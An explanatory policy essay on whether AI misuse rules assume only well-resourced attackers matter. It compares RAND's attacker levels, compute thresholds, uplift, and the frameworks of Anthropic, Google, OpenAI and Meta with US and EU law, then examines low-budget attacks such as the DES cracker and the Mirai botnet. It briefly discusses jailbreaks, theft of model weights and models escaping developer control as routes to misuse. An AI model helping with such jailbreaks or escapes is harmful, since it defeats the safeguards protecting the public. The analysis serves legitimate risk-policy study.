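# Do AI misuse threat models wrongly assume that only well-resourced actors can cause serious harm?

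## What does a threat model assume about an attacker?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as using a chatbot to write scam emails or to get help with a pathogen for a terrorist attack. Governments and AI companies have written rules against it, but many of these rules apply only to the largest models or to the developers with the most computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the American research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that protections built around large models leave "serious security holes" around small ones, which now run on hardware that anyone can buy. Critics also make a broader claim, that the people who write the rules imagine the attacker as a state or a rich organisation and overlook individuals with a laptop and no budget.

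### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what means they have, what they would target, and what harm could result. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of something worth protecting, such as a piece of data or a computer system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, adapts the idea to AI. It recommends that developers write down who might misuse a model, for what task, how the model would help, and how that would lead to harm.

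In an example of invoice fraud, the attacker is one person who writes poor English and has a few hundred dollars. The means are a language model on a home computer, a list of company email addresses and a bank account in somebody else's name. The target is an accounts clerk at a building firm. The model writes an email imitating one of the firm's suppliers, gives that account as the supplier's new one and answers the clerk's questions. The clerk pays, and the harm is the money lost.

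Changing one part of a threat model affects the others. With twenty accomplices, the same attacker can defraud hundreds of firms. If the clerk always phones a supplier before changing its bank details, the email won't work, however well the model writes. This is why the U.S. AI Safety Institute holds that misuse risk does not depend on the model alone. Harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. In the fraud, for example, the model cannot supply the bank account. The institute's draft adds that, for weapons, existing controls on physical materials may matter far more than anything a model can do. It also notes that one ability can belong to several threat models, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

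### Rich in one thing, poor in another

"Well-resourced" covers at least money, skill, people, time, computing power and access, which may mean a laboratory, a controlled material or a job inside the target organisation. Attackers rarely have these in equal measure. A disgruntled researcher at an AI company may have little money but hold a login that a foreign intelligence service would spend millions to get. A ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) has money and programmers but probably nobody who can grow a virus, while a doctoral student in virology can grow one but lacks the money and programmers.

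An attacker can also substitute some of these resources for others, at rates that change over time. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. The buyer needs little of the skill that went into designing it. Computing power can be cheap too. Puri simulated campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images, and estimated that ten older data-centre chips, on sale second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would provide more computing power than any of the campaigns needed. The estimate covers only the cost of hardware, and Puri concedes that it does not show whether the small models in the simulation were good enough for the campaigns to work.

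Cost estimates also mislead when the attacker is a state. A way of breaking into a web browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one can reuse it for much less. RAND therefore warns against judging a state's capacity by the full cost of a single attack.

The same report nevertheless puts attackers on one scale, because a company deciding how much security to buy needs some ordering of the people it is defending against. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel about protecting research secrets, reprint the definitions:

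| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
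| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The levels rate operations, not actors, so an intelligence agency's minor operation may be rated OC2. The single scale works least well at OC3, which groups an employee with a grudge with a world-renowned criminal group because, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, defending against either costs about the same. OC1, OC2 and the lone insider are low-resource attackers, meaning people or small groups with little money, skill, staff or computing power, and it helps to specify each time which of these they lack. OC4 and OC5 are well-resourced, and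 a ten-person syndicate is on the border between the two categories.

Attackers at a low level can still do harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several ways of stealing research secrets as feasible even at OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. These methods rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. The ratings are expert judgements about single techniques, though, and a real theft usually combines several.

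The number of attackers matters as well as their capacity. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that one operation succeeds, and RAND notes in the report that more attempts raise the chance that at least one will. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and there are 200 attempts, that chance is about 87%. A threat model that ranks attackers by capacity without counting them will underrate the threat from weak attackers, who are presumably the most numerous.

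The scale was designed to describe attempts to steal from a technology company, so "skill" mostly means skill in breaking into computers, and the definitions don't include a laboratory or the attacker's own computing power. The scale is therefore reasonably good for assessing cyberattacks but applies only loosely to biological attacks.

### Models, computing power and uplift

An AI model is a computer program that, today, has usually learned its task from data. It stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, or weights, often billions of them. Training means adjusting those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The developer pays for training, while whoever runs the model pays for inference each time. Using more compute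 for inference can make the same model better at hard problems, a technique the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls inference-time scaling.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Users reach it through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that when people run a model on their own machines, others are less able to monitor misuse.

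Many open-weight models are far too big for a home computer, so an attacker who wants to use one has to rent machines. Puri sets the limit for small models at 30 billion parameters, because compression lets models below that size run on low-cost hardware. Thirty billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but only 15 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits each, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

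A compute threshold is a legal limit, counted in training operations, above which a model or its developer has extra duties. The European Union's is 10²⁵ and California's is 10²⁶. These thresholds measure the developer's resources, not the attacker's. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it, and running it, called *inference*, takes little computing power by comparison. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes about two operations per parameter. A 400-token scam email from a 30-billion-parameter model then takes some 2.4 × 10¹³ operations, so an attacker could write about 400 billion such emails before using up 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that none of the compute thresholds it reviews addresses inference. The alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of the computing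 power used to build it. That is closer to what an attacker gets, though it still doesn't account for who the attacker is.

The advantage an attacker gets from a model is called uplift, which is how much better they do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. A model can provide dangerous facts without providing any uplift if a search engine would have found them as quickly. Uplift studies therefore compare people given a model with people given, for example, only the internet. If 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with web search and 40 of 100 finish it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points.

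Uplift also differs from one attacker to the next. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart from an AI security company, classifies uplift by the attacker's expertise and the kind of help received. In the chart, a technical non-expert might gain the skill to run a whole attack alone, a cybercrime group might send tailored deceptive emails to far more people, and a state might gain new forms of attack. A model may help a novice a great deal but a state's specialists very little, or it may be useless to the novice because only specialists can steer it.

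### Three assumptions inside one charge

The critics object to three assumptions, and each objection needs different evidence. The attacker assumption is that only well-resourced attackers can do serious harm. The model assumption is that only frontier models add substantially to what an attacker can do. The spread assumption is that controls on frontier developers keep dangerous abilities from attackers for long enough to matter.

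The assumption about attackers and the assumption about models can fail separately. Suppose a lone novice can do serious harm, but only with help from the best closed model. The attacker assumption is then false and the model assumption true, and it makes sense to regulate frontier developers because they are the ones who can refuse to help the novice. So a law that covers only rich developers doesn't prove that its drafters feared only rich attackers, since they may have been worried about poor ones.

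Suppose instead that only states can do serious harm, but an ordinary open-weight model saves their staff months of work. The assumption about attackers would then be correct, but the assumption about AI models would be wrong, and rules for frontier models would not cover the model that helps the attackers.

The spread assumption holds only if defenders are ready by the time a dangerous ability spreads beyond frontier models. That depends largely on the open-weight lag, the interval between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Theft of a closed model's weights would cut this interval short, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights* is relevant to misuse. How long the lag needs to be depends on what defenders do in the meantime. With a nine-month lag, controls on frontier models are enough if hospitals need six months to repair their software, but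 not if they need two years. The model assumption can therefore be true on any given day while the spread assumption is false, because each dangerous ability can start at the frontier and still reach everyone else before defenders are ready.

### What counts as serious harm

The answer depends on what counts as "serious" harm. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on frontier developers reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.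 Information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so the statute includes a rough test of uplift.

The definition's numbers are useful, but its other conditions would exclude any harm done with a small model, which would make the model assumption true by definition. They would also exclude a cyberattack that a human gang directed with AI help, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The upper tier of serious harm is better defined by the numbers alone, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, regardless of the method or model used.

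The tier below it is harm that adds up over many victims. The FBI put 2023 losses from business email compromise, the type of scam that includes the invoice fraud, at $2.9 billion (cited by Puri). That is nearly three times California's threshold, but it is the total for many separate scams, with and without AI. Sexual extortion and faked intimate images also belong to this tier, though money is a poor measure of the damage they do. No statute sets a threshold for the tier as a whole, so an argument that such harm is serious has to rest on the total and on how much AI added to it.

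Much of the disagreement between critics and rule-makers may come from mixing the tiers. Puri mostly simulated campaigns in the lower tier, while SB 53 addresses the upper. Someone who cites fraud totals and someone who cites pathogens can both be right about who is dangerous. Puri also raises the case of an attacker who designs a deadly pathogen with very little computing power, but did not simulate it.

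## Which attackers do AI laws and company safety frameworks have in view?

Nearly all the rules on AI misuse are public, so it is easy to check whether rule-makers consider only well-resourced attackers. Some of the rules are laws or government orders: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, American controls on chip exports, and an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The others are company safety frameworks, in which an AI developer sets out which abilities would make its models dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them.

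The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but two laws now rely on them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give regulators a framework. So when a company writes "novice" into a threshold, the word may have some legal force.

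This section compares documents from four companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is voluntary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1. OpenAI has its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reprints Meta's cyber thresholds beside those of other companies.

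| Instrument | Attackers in the text | Models covered | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | None defined | General-purpose models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| California's SB 53 | None defined | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes |
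| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | None defined | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| US chip export controls | Foreign states and their armed forces | None; the rules cover chips | Military build-up, weapons of mass destruction, repression |
| US order of June 2026 | "Criminal actors"; unnamed "adversaries" | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | Cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" | Its own | Catastrophic chemical or biological attacks |
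| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" for weapons; none for cyber | Its own, chiefly frontier models | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm from weapons |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | "Novice actors"; "small organizations"; experts | Its own, above the legal lines | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Low, moderate and high skill for biology and chemistry; none for cyber | Its own frontier models | Catastrophic attacks, including large-scale fraud |

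### What the laws measure

The European, Californian and New York laws classify developers and models, not attackers. The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can add a model below that threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The Act mentions attackers only in its recitals, the non-binding introduction that explains the law, which warn that AI could lower "barriers to entry" for people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That concern makes most sense for people who can't yet build such weapons, because a state with a weapons programme has already overcome most of the barriers.

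SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic praised the law for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens, a reason that concerns compliance rather than who might attack. The law's definition of catastrophic risk gives a faint indication of the attacker its drafters had in mind, because it includes "expert-level" help with a weapon, which is most useful to someone who isn't an expert.

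New York's legislature first wrote the RAISE Act to cover developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 brought it close to SB 53, with the same revenue test and threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed weak attackers more explicitly. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one of its criteria for a dangerous model was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a specialised model could be dangerous well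 below frontier scale, so they did not fully share the model assumption either. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warned in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that focusing on the most advanced abilities could distract from the harm that existing models might do in combination with smaller, specialised tools.

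Trump's own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, drops computing power as a criterion. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of cyber ability (White House, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

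The order puts no obligation on developers. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a licensing scheme. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE.

Other parts of the order are about weaker attackers. The Attorney General is to prioritise prosecuting "anyone" who uses AI to break into a computer, whether the model is a covered one or a small one on a laptop. Federal agencies are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. A small criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service might attack a rural hospital, and the same defences would help against both.

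The chip export controls come closest to what the critics describe. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, though it has revised the details several times. Its stated concerns were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, which mainly involve states. The controls restrict access to large amounts of computing power, so they hardly affect a fraudster who already owns a gaming computer. But the drafters may have focused on states because export law is a poor tool against other attackers, so the controls do not show that they thought those attackers harmless.

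### Novices in the biological thresholds

The company frameworks are more explicit, and on biological and chemical weapons they mostly concern people with few resources. Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can significantly help individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to "novice actors" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google's threshold is uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". Meta's 2025 framework includes low- and moderate-skill actors in its threshold for known weapons of medium impact.

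These phrases describe attackers who lack different things. Anthropic and OpenAI specify a lack of skill but not how much money the attacker has, while Google refers to resources, which could mean money, skill or both. A rich sect with no biologists would be a novice in OpenAI's sense, but it might not count as "low to medium resourced" in Google's.

None of the four describes a complete beginner. A science graduate has already learned to follow a protocol, and probably to handle a pipette. The rules still protect against beginners, because a model should become able to help a graduate build a weapon before it can help someone with no training, and the safeguards triggered at that point apply to every user. A threshold based on complete beginners would protect less because it would trigger later.

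The higher thresholds cover stronger attackers. OpenAI's top tier includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's upper threshold is a model that could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, allowing a "well-resourced team" to design and use a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic's example team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. That budget would fit OC4 on RAND's scale, but the team would be far smaller than the hundred people RAND puts at that level and would not need state backing.

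The wording of this upper threshold has changed. In March 2025, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history. By early 2026 it referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", a phrase preserved in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of company policies. The current version dates from May 2026. Over about a year, the most capable biological attacker in the policy changed from a state to a well-funded group that might have no state behind it.

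The companies expect AI to help amateurs with known weapons before it helps specialists with new ones, and they plan their first serious safeguards around the amateurs. That is nearly the opposite of the assumption critics attribute to them, that only well-resourced actors can cause serious harm. These policies are already in effect. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on its models' answers, for the threshold about people with basic training. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that Google's models remained below the equivalent threshold, its critical level for biology, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

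### Vaguer attackers in the cyber thresholds

The attackers described vary much more for cyberattacks. In the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Microsoft's High level refers to a "low- to medium-skilled actor". Its Critical level includes either a low-skilled actor who can exploit major vulnerabilities or a "well-resourced and expert actor" with new strategies against well-defended targets. Amazon describes someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Magic, a small AI company, describes a malicious undergraduate-level computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on computing power to break critical infrastructure. That attacker has modest skill and no apparent staff but a lot of money, a combination that a single scale from weak to strong can't represent.

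Google's cyber threshold is enough uplift in "high impact cyber attacks" to add severe harm. Meta's thresholds describe results, such as a fully automated break-in at a company that follows best security practice, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Jackson and colleagues classify both companies as concerned with highly skilled attackers, apparently because the attacks are difficult, since neither threshold specifies who would carry them out. But if a model can do the whole job for much less than a criminal would charge, a person with little skill could presumably order it.

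OpenAI's two documents differ in how they specify the attacker. The Preparedness Framework sets its High threshold for cyber at a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", without specifying whose operations. In the compliance framework, OpenAI adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". At the top tier, which the Preparedness Framework calls Critical, the attacker could be anyone able to state a high-level goal, because the model can do the rest of the work of planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High, but has since announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.

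The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company's separate compliance framework for SB 53 does cover cyber offence. A reader who consulted only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic ignored hackers, whatever their resources.

Jackson and colleagues have two complaints about these thresholds. First, companies often don't make clear whether they are testing a model in the hands of a novice or an expert, and so may underestimate what an expert could do with it. This is the opposite of the critics' worry, and it is a fair warning against assuming that every unspecified attacker is a strong one. Second, and in support of the critics, companies concentrate on novel, dramatic abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched network, and may overlook how AI changes the ordinary methods, like phishing, that low-resource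 attackers rely on heavily.

The frameworks concentrate on dramatic attacks because of the kind of harm they cover. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes their subject as "high-severity or extreme risks", which excludes most frauds and faked intimate images. Anthropic leaves such matters to its usage policy and other work. Meta's 2025 framework is the exception, with a threshold for automated scams that cause widespread economic damage. Puri is mostly right that the rules neglect cheap fraud, but the frameworks leave it out mainly because each fraud does limited harm, rather than because the attacker has little money.

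### Stronger attackers in the rules on theft

When companies protect model weights, they plan for a different attacker, one who might break in and copy the model. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A company at SL4 should be able to stop most operations at OC4.

For all its misuse thresholds, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to RAND's SL2. It recommends SL4 for an AI that could fully automate Google's own AI research. Anthropic similarly grades its recommendations for the whole industry, with precautions against "opportunistic theft" at the threshold about people with basic training and security roughly at SL4 at the threshold about novel weapons. Its own firm plan for novel weapons is less demanding and includes only protections at least as strong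 as its present ASL-3 package. OpenAI's compliance framework lists security measures, including staff screening and monitoring, but doesn't grade them by attacker.

These security rules deal with stealing a model's weights from a company's servers, which takes far more skill than misusing the model through its app, so they don't show that the companies fear only rich attackers. A novice who wants help with a pathogen will type a request into the app or look for a jailbreak (wording that gets a request past a model's safeguards). Google uses this difference in skill to justify its level of security for weapons risks, saying that the actors who would gain most from the model are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at RAND's OC3, the level of crime syndicates and insiders.

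Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its threat model for known weapons involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. The company thought a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this, and added that few employees could steal the model anyway.

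A weakness in both arguments is that the person who steals the weights need not be the person who misuses them. An attacker at OC3 or above could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and a novice could then download them without breaking into anything. Google partly concedes this when it warns that a leak of weights with this ability "could be highly damaging". Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route, but the number of employees able to steal a model matters less than it suggests, because a single theft and upload would be enough to give novices access.

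A theft by strong attackers can also shorten the open-weight lag for novices, which connects the attacker assumption to the spread assumption. Google's cyber section gives another reason for stopping at Level 2+. Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so the benefits of tighter security would not justify the harm to innovation. Whether it is right depends on how quickly defenders can adapt, and Google gives no figure for that.

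### Which of the three assumptions the rules make

| Instrument | Attacker assumption | Model assumption | Spread assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rejected by implication | Mostly made; regulators can add models below the line | Relied on |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Rejected by implication | Made | Relied on |
| US chip export controls | Not stated, but only states are in view | Made, in that the target is large-scale computing | Relied on, for chips |
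| US order of June 2026 | Rejected | Made for testing, not for prosecution | Partly; the order also calls for stronger defences |
| Anthropic | Rejected for known weapons | Not stated; covers only its own models | Doubted unless other developers act too |
| Google | Rejected for weapons; open for cyber | Mostly made; some checks on lesser models | Doubted unless the whole field acts |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | Rejected | Made, through the legal lines | Relied on |
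| Meta, 2025 framework | Rejected for weapons; open for cyber | Mostly made, for its own models | Relied on |

The table's entries are inferences from scope and wording, since no drafter set out to answer these questions. None of these instruments claims that only well-resourced attackers can do serious harm, and several come close to contradicting it. The critics' broader charge is wrong about the biological rules and unproven for cyberattacks.

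The model assumption is harder to read from the documents. A company's framework covers the company's own models because it controls no others, so the narrow scope says little about what its staff believe about everyone else's. OpenAI's own policy, unlike its compliance framework, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Google may also run lighter checks on models "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment. The laws are better evidence, because legislators could have chosen a wider scope and mostly didn't. Even there, cost is a possible motive, and it is not obvious that a lawmaker who exempts a small firm thinks its models harmless. (Whether training compute is a good measure of danger is a separate question.)

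The companies openly acknowledge the weakness of the spread assumption. Google writes that its mitigations would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly for this reason. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if others don't.

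Google's release policy matters for low-resource attackers because it lets the company consider what other public models can do when deciding whether to release a model that has reached a dangerous level. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing Google's probably adds little risk. The same reasoning can lower the security Google requires for weights, and Google also leaves room to publish weights openly if it judges the benefits greater than the risks. Comparing models this way is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer does it, the least careful one sets the standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across developers. Anthropic permits a similar argument, but it must publish an analysis of the competition, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must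 approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role.

The thresholds are less prone to this drift than the release decisions. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. For its upper threshold, Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. With a fixed baseline, a model that helps novices crosses the threshold even if other models already help them just as much.

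A safety framework can describe the right attackers without committing the company to do much to stop them. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning, and phrases like "as appropriate" left major decisions to the company.

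Some policies now prepare for the possibility that controls on frontier developers will fail. The June 2026 order sets up voluntary early access to models and also directs federal agencies to strengthen cyber defences. In the same month, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that governments combine duties for developers of the most capable models with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Such defences would help against an attacker using any model, including one from a developer with no framework. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that Mistral, Zhipu and four other firms had promised frameworks but not published them, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one. Several of these companies release open-weight models, which a low-resource attacker can download without needing approval.

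## When have attackers with few resources caused serious harm?

We can test the attacker assumption, the belief that only well-resourced attackers can do serious harm, directly against past attacks. In each case here, somebody succeeded with less than the defenders thought an attack would take. Sometimes the defenders had overestimated the price of equipment, and sometimes they had misjudged what the attacker wanted or who already had access. Language models were involved only in two code-breaking records from September 2026, which harmed nobody.

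### Breaking codes on a small budget

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher for unclassified data in 1977. Its keys are 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion of them, and anyone who can try them all can read any message encrypted with DES. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that was campaigning against the government's encryption policy, American officials claimed in the 1990s that governments could not do this, or that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to read one message. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer outside the group, also said at the time that the Justice Department and the FBI had been denying that a cheap machine could do this.

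In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine to crack messages encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It used an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips to try more than 88 billion keys a second. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. The machine found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of all possible keys. Trying all of them would have taken nine and a half days.

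Volunteers had already broken DES by linking their computers over the internet. O'Reilly, which published the machine's designs as a book, said those efforts involved up to 22,000 people and more than 50,000 processors. A spy or a criminal could hardly have recruited that many strangers in secret. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie pointed out that one machine in a locked room was a more realistic threat.

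The builders had little money by a government's standards but plenty of skill, since EFF worked with two specialist firms. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less. On RAND's scale, $250,000 falls between the budgets of a lone professional (OC2) and a crime syndicate (OC3). In 2006 a team from the universities of Bochum and Kiel built a slower DES-breaking machine from about $10,000 of parts, which brought the cost down to the OC2 level.

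The officials' claim failed because chips kept getting cheaper while the key stayed the same length. Most experts had never accepted the claim. Cryptographers had said for twenty years that a 56-bit key was too short, and the machine mainly made their warnings harder to ignore.

The records of September 2026 concern RSA, a cipher that depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. The company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020 when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, Gudipati's (2026) entry in a catalogue of prime numbers, gives that date. Stephen Weis of Anthropic raised the record to 896 bits sixteen days later.

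Scientific American at first reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but PostQuantum.com's later *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) credits AI coding agents with both records. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the two men ran the software on idle machines. The agents therefore mostly saved specialist labour, and the work still required substantial hardware. Cook's *New RSA number factored* compares an 862-bit RSA key to a 74-bit key for a cipher like DES, which would take about 260,000 times as many guesses to break as DES itself. Using idle machines costs their owner little, but an attacker without them would have to rent hardware.

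Weis warned that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre fleets of graphics processors. Those organisations are not low-resource attackers, and most websites that use RSA have keys of at least 2,048 bits. The RSA records are therefore weaker evidence about attackers with few resources than the DES machine is. Neither was an attack, since both involved solving puzzles published as challenges, and a thief would also have had to intercept somebody's messages.

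### A botnet of cameras and routers

A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one person controls. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, that person makes them all send traffic to one website until it can no longer serve real visitors. Large sites defend themselves by having enough capacity to absorb the attacks they consider likely, so the defence depends on a guess about attackers' resources. In September 2016 Schneier wrote that somebody was probing the companies that run the core of the internet, and that his first guesses would be China or Russia. The probes may have been unrelated to Mirai, the botnet that made headlines the same month, but his guesses show whom a well-informed observer suspected when attacks were large.

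The Mirai botnet hit a well-known security blogger's site and the hosting company OVH with nearly one terabit of traffic per second, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In October it nearly halted internet access for many people on the US East Coast. Three Americans pleaded guilty in federal court in December 2017 to creating the botnet. They were 20 and 21, slightly older than the "teen scammers" in the title of Computerworld's *Mirai botnet explained*, and one had studied at Rutgers University. They had been involved in hosting servers for the computer game Minecraft, where knocking a rival's server offline could win customers.

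Mirai scanned the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders and tried about sixty factory-set combinations of user name and password, which many owners had never changed, so the students didn't need a secret flaw. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reports a peak of 600,000 infected devices. If a third of them had joined an attack of one terabit per second, each would have had to send about five megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. The students had no large computers of their own, and device owners around the world paid for the hardware, electricity and bandwidth.

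A single short list of passwords worked on hundreds of thousands of devices. The usual estimate of what such an attack cost had assumed that the attacker would have to pay for capacity or break into computers one by one. The victims could do little about it, because the insecure cameras belonged to other people. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could now "threaten even some of the best-defended targets".

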